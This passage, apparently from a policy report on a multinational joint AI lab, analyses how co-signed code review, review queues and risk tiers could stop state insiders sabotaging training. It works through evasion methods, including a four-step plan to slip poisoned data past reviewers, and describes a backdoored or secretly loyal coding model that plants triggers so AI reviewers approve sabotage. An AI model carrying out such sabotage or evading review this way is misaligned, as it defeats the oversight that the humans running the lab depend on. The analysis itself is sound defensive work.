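But if three shares are enough, B, D and E could also open their backups in secret on any ordinary day, which the quorum of four was meant to prevent. No way of dividing the key can prevent this and still allow a legitimate recovery by the same three states, because both use the same shares. The states could keep the only backup in a vault in E and post observers there so that nobody could open it unnoticed, but E could then refuse to let anyone in.

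## When the second signatory cannot judge the work

A digital signature can prove that E's officer approved a file, but not that the officer would have noticed a problem with it. The approval is useful as a check only to the extent that the officer was likely to notice one.

If a reviewer has probability d of detecting a particular act of sabotage, the sabotage gets past one reviewer with probability 1 − d, and past k reviewers who work independently with probability (1 − d)^k. If d is 0.3, two reviewers miss it 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If d is 0.02, two reviewers miss it 96 percent of the time, and the lab would need about 35 reviewers to match the pair with d = 0.3.

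The formula fails if reviewers rely on each other. A second reviewer who signs whatever the first has signed adds nothing, so with d = 0.3 the sabotage gets through 70 percent of the time. If both read less carefully because they know a colleague is also reading, and d drops to 0.15 for each, it gets through 72 percent of the time, slightly more often than with one careful reviewer alone.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still have the same blind spots. Suppose each catches 60 percent of one kind of sabotage and none of another kind, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer catches 30 percent overall, but the pair lets 58 percent through, instead of the 49 percent expected if their misses were independent. Adding more reviewers with the same training could not bring that below 50 percent.

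### What people catch in code

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, planted two flaws in 160 lines of code and had 150 volunteers, most of them software engineers, review it. The code wrote users' personal details to a log file when the database returned an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak. Of the 33 reviewers who got no special instructions, one (3 percent) found the logging flaw and seven (21 percent) found the password flaw. Among reviewers told to look for security problems, 46 percent found the logging flaw and 62 percent found the password flaw. Also giving them a checklist made no significant difference, even when it listed only items relevant to that code.

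By the formula, two independent reviewers would both miss the logging flaw 94 percent of the time without instructions, and 29 percent of the time if they were looking for security problems. Some people who missed the MD5 flaw thought finding it was somebody else's job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

Both flaws were well-known mistakes in a short program, so d is probably lower for sabotage that an expert has hidden in a large one. Paid professionals might try harder than the volunteers, whose only reward was a $5 donation to charity, but they can still miss flaws. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

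Adding reviewers may not help much either. *SeRe* (2026) cites Thompson and Wagner, who studied 3,126 open-source projects and found that those with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but that the number of reviewers made little difference.

### Nurses who already know the answer

Researchers have measured how well two-person checks work in hospitals, which have used them for decades. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. For most medicines, the hospital required a second nurse to check the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer.

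The nurses nearly always did a second check when the rules required one. But in 92.5 percent of these cases the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses got an independent check. Doses with a second check had about as many errors as doses without one. Westbrook and colleagues could not tell whether independent checks would have worked better, because there were so few of them.

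A 2026 trial suggests that two checkers catch more errors than one, though the gain is smaller than the formula predicts. In simulations with planted errors, nurses working alone caught 66 percent, and pairs who checked independently caught 78 percent. If each nurse's chance of catching an error had been independent of the other's, the pairs would have caught about 89 percent. Pairing did not significantly help nurses with less than five years' experience. They caught 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, presumably because they expected a colleague to find whatever they missed.

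In the joint lab, A's engineer would often explain a change to B's reviewer before the reviewer read it. That would be the same kind of check as most of those in Sydney.

### XZ Utils

An author's reputation can also influence a reviewer. In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools found on most Linux systems. According to *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the attacker had made honest contributions for years. The project's long-time maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, had gradually trusted the attacker with more of the work, including publishing releases.

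The attacker hid encoded data in test files and activated it with a build script that was only in the published releases, so anyone who reviewed the project's shared code would not have seen the script. The backdoor reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions before an engineer investigating slow logins found it by chance.

The joint lab could prevent part of this by building its programs only from reviewed code. It would be harder to stop reviewers from trusting someone who had earned their trust. B could send an excellent engineer who does two years of honest work, fixes other people's mistakes and becomes the person everyone asks for help. By the end, A's reviewers might be reading that engineer's changes much less carefully than anyone else's. Two years' salary is a small cost for an intelligence service.

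### When only one state has the experts

Suppose state A leads in AI, and its reviewers catch 30 percent of sabotage in the training code, while reviewers from states B and E catch 2 percent. If B's engineer sabotages a change, it gets past A's reviewer 70 percent of the time. If A's engineer does it, A's own reviewer may be part of the plot, so the lab depends on B or E. The sabotage then gets through 98 percent of the time, or 96 percent if B and E both review it. Although the two-person rule applies to every state, it protects A much better than it protects the others.

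B would also find it hard to refuse to sign. If its reviewer understands only 50 of the 200 changes submitted in a month, rejecting the other 150 would stop the lab and look like a strategic veto. Not understanding a change is an honest reason to reject it, but no government would want to keep admitting that in writing. The reviewer will probably ask A's engineer for an explanation instead, and sign if it sounds plausible.

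The U.S. Air Force avoids this problem by requiring each member of a two-person team to be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The joint lab could set a similar test for signatories, but at first perhaps only state A's signatories would pass, and the other states would then have no say in a model they had helped pay for.

A could teach the others to judge its work, but some of what they need to learn is what A most wants to keep secret. Any competent programmer can spot a data loader that reads an extra folder. But to judge whether an unusual mix of training data improves the model or makes it favour A, a reviewer needs to know how A builds its best models, and B could use that knowledge to build its own. A might therefore contribute only methods that its rivals already know, which would make the code easier to check but the model worse.

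### Improving the odds

Blind checks are probably the easiest remedy to adopt. The hospital in Sydney had to trust its nurses not to share their answers, but the lab's review software could enforce independence by hiding the author's name, the author's explanation and the other reviewer's verdict until each reviewer had recorded an opinion. However, inexperienced reviewers would take longer and learn less than if they worked beside an expert.

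If the lab tested its pairs with planted faults, it could also estimate d. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50, their d for faults of that kind is probably between 0.2 and 0.45. If they catch none, it is probably below 0.06. The same test can show whether two reviewers share blind spots. If each catches 15 of 50 and their chances of catching a fault are independent, together they should catch 25 or 26. If together they catch only 18, the second signature adds little. Reviewers who know that some faults are planted may also look harder, as Braz's volunteers did when researchers told them to look for security problems.

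However, the scores would be useful to an attacker, since they would show B which faults A's reviewers tend to miss. To limit this, each state could see only its own detailed results and whether the others had met a minimum score. B's reviewers might also fail on purpose, to get more training from A or to have an excuse for approving B's sabotage later.

Smaller changes are easier to understand, but an attacker can split sabotage across several of them. In *CyberDual*, AI attackers planted flaws for AI reviewers to find. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 missed 2 percent of the flaws when each was in a single routine change, and 24 percent when attackers could spread a flaw over a long series of changes. The tasks differed in other ways too, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. The lab should still have someone review each month's changes together as well as individually.

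Smaller states could hire neutral experts. A may prefer this to training B's staff, because fewer people would learn A's methods. But most people who can judge frontier training code have worked for the companies that write it, and may want to work for them again. Most of those companies would be in A. If E hired the only competent reviewers outside A, E's approval would become even more valuable to anyone trying to buy it.

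Placing trainees from the other states in A's teams would help more in the long run. A could teach them with code from an older model that it no longer needs to protect. This would take years, and A's teachers might leave out the tricks that A planned to use. The other states should therefore test the trainees with faults that A had no part in choosing.

### When an AI model writes the code

AI now writes most of the new code at some leading developers. According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Google's engineers still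 have to approve that code.

This leaves reviewers with much more to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI agents had turned code review into a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If the joint lab's output grew in the same way, reviewers would have to either slow the work or lower d by checking each change less carefully.

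AI models can also review code, and they are good at finding ordinary software flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had accidentally introduced security flaws into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78 percent of the flaws, and the weakest found 32.5 percent. In *CyberDual*, three AI reviewers caught 85 to 91 percent of 1,088 deliberate flaws.

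These rates are higher than those of Braz's volunteers, though the tasks were very different. The models could also narrow the gap between the states. GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, found 75 percent of the accidental flaws, not significantly fewer than Grok found. E could run such a model on its own machines without asking A to teach it anything.

But these results may not carry over to sabotage of a training run. Every flaw in *CyberDual* made a program crash in a way that a test could confirm, whereas no simple test can confirm that a reward model slightly favours B. On the accidental flaws, the eight models averaged 73 percent for memory-handling errors but only about 52 percent for logic errors, and a rigged data loader is more like a logic error.

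E's signatory would also have to judge whatever the AI reviewer reported. In about two-thirds of the cases where a model missed an accidental flaw, it had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial reviewer, CodeRabbit, on twelve vulnerable changes. CodeRabbit blocked ten but correctly explained and supported its decision for only four. A's engineer could fix the fault E's model reported, leave the real one in place, and get E's signature.

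Rejecting every change the model flags would not work either. Grok flagged at least one problem in 92.5 percent of the accidental cases even after developers had fixed the original flaw. Some of those problems may be real, but E would need an expert to tell which.

### Whose model reviews

Two reviewers that run the same model have learned the same things and tend to miss the same faults, so they are not independent. Even different models share many errors. The table compares what got past several reviewers with what the formula predicts for independent errors.

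| Test | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models on 265 accidental flaws | All eight missed 23 | Fewer than 1 |
| GPT-5.6 sol on the 63 accidental flaws that GPT-6 sol missed | Missed 59 | About 28 |
| GPT-6-Sol on planted flaws that a Claude reviewer missed | Missed about a third | About 9 percent |

GPT-5.6 sol finds 56 percent of accidental flaws on its own but only 6 percent of those its successor misses, so it is almost useless as a second reviewer for that model. A reviewer from another company does much better, though not as well as it would if the two models' misses were independent. Some flaws may be hard for every model, which would also produce this pattern.

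Researchers have measured the same effect in panels of AI models that judge answers. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. For the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of a thousand would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

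It is less clear how much a state gains by choosing a model from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But it also found that changing the model family did not remove the shared errors.

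The problems so far are honest mistakes. If A had put a backdoor into a model that both B and E used for reviews, a single trigger in the code could lead both to sign. If the lab's engineers also used that model to write code, the model could add the trigger itself. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding model that writes nearly all new software for nine months. Once its developer finds out, nobody can tell which code is safe, and companies and governments have to rewrite years of work.

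Each state should therefore choose its own review model and run it on its own machines. If B's reviewers used a model on A's servers, A could read everything they sent and change the model without telling them. Each state should also keep its choice secret, as it would its private data filter, so that nobody can test sabotage against a copy beforehand.

E has no model of its own, but it could run one from A's companies and one from B's. A model secretly loyal to A might overlook A's sabotage, but it would have no reason to overlook B's. E's signatory could refuse any change that either model flagged until a person had investigated it. That person would still need to understand the code, and E might have only a few people who do.

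## What co-signing costs in time and which steps need it

If E has only a few people who can judge training code, every change that needs their approval has to wait for them. Suppose an engineer from A submits a fix to the data loader. The fix waits until a reviewer from another side is free to read it. If the reviewer objects, they discuss whether the objection is sound. If it is, the engineer reworks the fix and it goes back into the queue. If they cannot agree, they escalate the dispute to the five governments.

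*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) found that code changes are delayed both before a reviewer first responds and after acceptance, while they wait to be merged into the official version of the code. Software can remove the second delay by merging a change as soon as it has the required approvals. The study also found that developers with a good record get a faster first response. In a joint lab, that would help an insider who had spent two years earning trust.

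### A queue for five states

Suppose the lab requires a foreign signature on every change, including experiments, under these assumptions:

- Engineers submit 100 changes a day, 20 from each state.
- Each state has four reviewers.
- A review takes 30 minutes on average, though some take much longer.
- Some reviewers work in their own capitals, so everyone's hours overlap for only four hours a day. All submitting and reviewing happens then.

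Each reviewer can handle eight changes a day, so the 20 of them can handle 160. That is well above the daily load, but the work is uneven. Software assigns each change at random to an eligible reviewer from another side, so that authors cannot pick a friend. A and C cannot review each other's changes, and neither can B and D, but E's reviewers can review changes from all the other sides. Each of E's reviewers therefore gets about 6.7 changes a day, and every other reviewer gets about 4.6.

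If reviews take up a share ρ of a reviewer's time, the standard formula for a single queue gives

average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

People wait an average of 30 minutes for a reviewer who is busy half the time and four and a half hours for one who is busy 90 percent of the time, because the busier reviewer has almost no spare time to clear a backlog.

| Changes a day | Load on E's reviewers | Wait for E | Load on other reviewers | Wait for others |
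|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 minutes | 34% | 16 minutes |
| 80 | 67% | 1 hour | 46% | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 83% | 2.5 hours | 57% | 40 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 5.5 hours | 63% | 51 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 11.5 hours | 66% | 58 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit | 69% | 66 minutes |

Going from 100 changes a day to 115 makes the wait for E more than four times as long. The wait is measured in reviewing hours, and the reviewing window is open for only a sixth of the day, so the elapsed time is six times as long. At 115 changes a day, a change assigned to E takes three days, including the half hour of reading.

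The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and that reviews vary a lot in length. Waits would be half as long if every review took exactly 30 minutes, and longer if engineers submitted most of their work just before deadlines.

The easiest remedy is to send E fewer changes. If the software balanced the load at 100 changes a day, each reviewer would get five, the average wait would be 50 minutes, and a change would take about eight hours of elapsed time. But E would see a quarter of the changes from A's side instead of a third. Giving each change to the next free reviewer would nearly eliminate the wait, but an insider could then hold back a change until an accomplice was the only reviewer free. A compromise is to pick two reviewers at random and give the change to the less busy one. This would cut the wait to about 15 minutes and still be hard to manipulate.

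Requiring approval from four states on every change would not work. Each change would need three reviews from outside the author's state, so the 20 reviewers could review only 53 changes a day.

Disputes, rework and escalation add to the eight hours. Suppose one change in ten leads to a dispute that lasts eight hours, 15 percent need a day of rework and a second review, and one in 500 goes to the governments for a week. On average, disputes then add 0.8 hours per change, rework 4.8 hours and escalation 0.3 hours, bringing the total to about 14 hours. Escalation barely affects the average, but a week's delay would matter a great deal if the disputed change were needed to restart the main training run.

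### What companies have measured

A single company also reviews its code, so distrust accounts for only part of those 14 hours. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied logs of nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median review took less than four hours. According to *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, a summary of the study, small changes took under an hour and larger ones about five, while other companies reported more than 15 hours. Google's changes were small, with a median of 24 lines, and fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. The 2022 study of waiting times cites earlier research in which reviews at Google, Microsoft and open-source projects took about 24 hours, presumably because that research measured a longer part of the process.

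AI has since strained these queues. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells software analytics, on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes, but reviews took 91 percent longer and the average change was 154 percent larger.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one firm that had told its engineers to double their output. Completion times rose until the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish. Among changes that a person reviewed in substance, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours. The overall figure later improved, mainly because the share of changes getting such a review fell from about 48 percent to 21 percent. Changes that did get one still took longer than before the mandate.

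A joint lab under pressure to finish a model could easily make the same trade, and its average delay would then look better every month. The lab should therefore publish both its waiting times and the share of changes that received a substantive foreign review.

Meta has reduced its queue more deliberately. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that automatically reviews changes it rates as low-risk. Across more than 535,000 changes, the median review took 35 percent less time than review by people. Low-risk changes would probably have been quicker to review anyway, so some of that gain may not be due to RADAR. Still, RADAR shows that a very large company can sort changes by risk and reserve human review for those that need it.

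### Why fewer accidents is the wrong measure

*Streamlining change approval* summarises 2019 findings from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Organisations that required approval from an outside board or senior manager delivered software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. Slow approval also led teams to release larger batches of changes less often, which was associated with more failures.

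Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had similar doubts about change boards, the committees that approve changes to a firm's computer systems. Financial firms reported nearly 1,000 serious incidents in 2019, and the FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* lists changes as one of the top causes of disruption. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the FCA's finding that the boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none all year.

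This evidence is about accidents. DORA counts a change as failed when it disrupts a service or needs an urgent repair. A well-made backdoor does neither, so DORA would count it as a success. The failure rate could therefore be the same whether outside approval stopped every saboteur or none. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that saboteurs expect a competent reviewer and never submit their changes, or equally that the board signs whatever it receives.

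Two of DORA's findings should carry over to sabotage. First, if approval takes three days, engineers will bundle a week's work into one large change, and a hidden line is harder to find among 2,000 than among 40. Second, DORA recommends review by peers who know the work, and considers that enough for segregation of duties. A reviewer from B who sits in the same team as A's engineer would meet DORA's standard for a peer while still counting as an outsider by the lab's standard. Such a reviewer would also be faster than a committee of five ambassadors and understand the work better.

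### Delay measured in AI progress

Most waiting does not delay the whole project, because engineers work on something else in the meantime. But suppose 40 approvals per release do delay it. Each approval would take the joint lab 14 hours, compared with about eight hours at a company with four-hour reviews and the same rate of rework. Over 40 approvals, the difference is nine to ten days.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a measure that can translate those days into capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. At that rate, a ten-day delay leaves a lab with a model whose time horizon is about 6 percent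 shorter than it would otherwise have been, and a six-week delay makes it about 23 percent shorter.

This conversion is crude. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The conversion also assumes that all work stops during the delay, which is seldom true.

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining, the long first stage, would start six weeks late, but research would continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Using its model, the group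 estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought this figure slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use the improvements in the later run.

Delays that slow the research itself add much more time. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland's group estimated that a lab that continued this practice would automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays were about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence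 by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These figures all come from one forecasting model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain its results are. But if they are roughly right, a 14-day delay to every AI model sets progress back several times as much as a single six-week delay. This is a reason for the joint lab to require fewer signatures on experiments, which researchers run every day, than on releases, which happen a few times a year.

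Whether lost progress matters depends on who is outside the lab. Lifland wants AI development to slow down because he expects it to take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to slow down alone, so he favours an international agreement. If the joint lab included every serious competitor, a ten-day delay per release would mean little more for its members than using the previous model for ten more days, and it might give their evaluators useful time.

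Co-signing delays can use up the joint lab's lead over a capable rival that stays outside the project. Suppose the lab starts 60 days ahead and would match the rival's pace without the delays. If it makes three releases a year and each is nearly ten days late, it loses about 29 days a year and its lead disappears in about two years. Its members would then be under pressure to drop signatures just as tampering became more rewarding. A member with a good national programme might even welcome the loss, and would then have more reason to use deliberate delay as a veto.

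### Sorting steps into risk tiers

DORA warns against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then have no time for the changes that need concentration. A risk tier is a class of training steps that share an approval rule because an error or attack there would do similar harm. The lab could score each step from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on how hard an error or attack would be to undo, how likely later checks would be to miss it, and how much of the model or how many users it could affect.

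| Step | Hard to undo | Hard to see later | Reach | Total | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment on confined machines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None; automatic log |
| Restart from a registered checkpoint | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | One foreign reviewer |
| Change to shared training code | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | One foreign reviewer |
| New batch of training data | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | One foreign reviewer, by exception |
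| Change to the shared data filter | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Four of five states |
| New reward model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Four of five states |
| Handing over the weights | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Four of five states |

Steps that score 3 or 4 need only a log, those that score 5 to 7 need one reviewer from another side, and those that score 8 or 9 need the full quorum. The scores are judgments, and the states would argue about them. Code scores lower than data for visibility because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, security tools can flag a modified program, while poisoned data becomes part of what the model learns and leaves no obvious mark.

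Experiments score low only if their results stay in the freer zone that the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows outside the weight enclaves. An experimental filter meant for the main run belongs in the same tier as the main run's filter.

Training data does not fit the scheme because batches score as high as a filter but arrive too often for four signatures. The lab would have to rely on one foreign reviewer per batch and on each state's private filters, which makes the shared filter even more important.

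If a filter change needed only one foreign signature, B could get it through by deceiving or bribing one reviewer. With a quorum of four, B and D together would still need two of the other three states. Either alliance could block a change to the filter or the reward model, but that does limited damage because the old version keeps running. The first version of each has no predecessor, so the states should agree on those before training starts.

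Tiers would free a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose 70 of the 100 daily changes are experiments, 29 affect shared code, and one affects a filter or reward model. The shared code takes 14.5 hours of foreign review. If three foreign reviewers spend four hours each on the remaining change, the total is 26.5 of the 80 available hours. The load on reviewers falls from 62.5 percent to 33 percent, while the riskiest change gets 24 times as much review time as before. The lab could double the reading time for shared code and still use only about half of its reviewers' hours.

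### Splitting an attack into harmless pieces

An insider who knows the table will try to stay in its lower tiers. Suppose B's engineer wants the data loader to read a folder of poisoned documents, and spreads the work over two months:

1. An experiment saves 250 documents in a folder called "format-tests". This needs only a log entry.
2. A change to shared code lets the loader read several folders instead of one, which the lab will need anyway as its data grows. A's reviewer approves it.
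3. Another change tells the loader to include any folder whose name begins with "format". At the time, the only such folder on the training cluster holds approved data, and E's reviewer approves.
4. A routine clean-up job copies old test folders to the training cluster.

Each of the four steps has an innocent explanation, and nobody sees all of them. AI reviewers in the CyberDual experiment likewise missed far more flaws when attackers could spread them over many changes.

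The lab's best response is to review the combined effects of changes. Once a week, reviewers from all three sides could compare the whole training system with the last version they jointly approved, ignoring the small steps in between. They could also compare the files the loader opened with the approved list, which would expose the extra folder however it got there. If four reviewers each spent a full reviewing day on this, it would take 16 of the 400 reviewer-hours in a five-day week. But if the fourth step came just after a weekly review, the model could train on the poisoned folder for several days, so the file comparison should run continuously and the main run should save a checkpoint at each review.

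The lab could also use **random promotion**, moving a few low-tier changes into the next tier without warning. The more pieces an attack is split into, the more likely it is that at least one gets a stricter review. If the lab promotes 5 percent of low-tier changes, that chance is 19 percent for an attack in four pieces and 40 percent for an attack in ten.

But a stricter review may still find nothing, because smaller pieces look more harmless. If reviewers recognise a promoted piece as part of an attack only 5 percent of the time, they catch the ten-piece version about 2.5 percent of the time. Promotion works better if reviewers also read every recent change to the same component. If they then recognise the attack 30 percent of the time, the chance of catching it rises to at most 12 percent. The chance is lower if the promoted piece is reviewed before most of the others exist.

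At two hours per reviewer, reviewing these promotions would take about 16 hours a day and raise the reviewers' load from 33 to just over 50 percent. By the queue formula, that would roughly double the average wait for a review of a given length. Checking that nobody was abusing the tiers would use up about two-thirds of the time they had saved.

The draw must also be hard to cheat. Each side could commit to a secret number in advance, and the software could combine the three numbers after an engineer submits a change, so no side could predict the result. The lab should review promoted changes even if their authors withdraw them. Otherwise B's engineer could withdraw a promoted piece, wait a week and submit it again.

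Authors should not choose the tier for their own changes, because they could file a risky step as routine, as happened by accident with the warheads at Minot. Software can assign the tier from the files and machines a change touches, and any change to the tier table should need the full quorum. Even then, B could call a discovered piece an honest mistake and try again with another engineer. The lab should therefore count, for each state, the promoted changes that turn out to have an unexplained effect, since five from the same state probably would not all be accidents.
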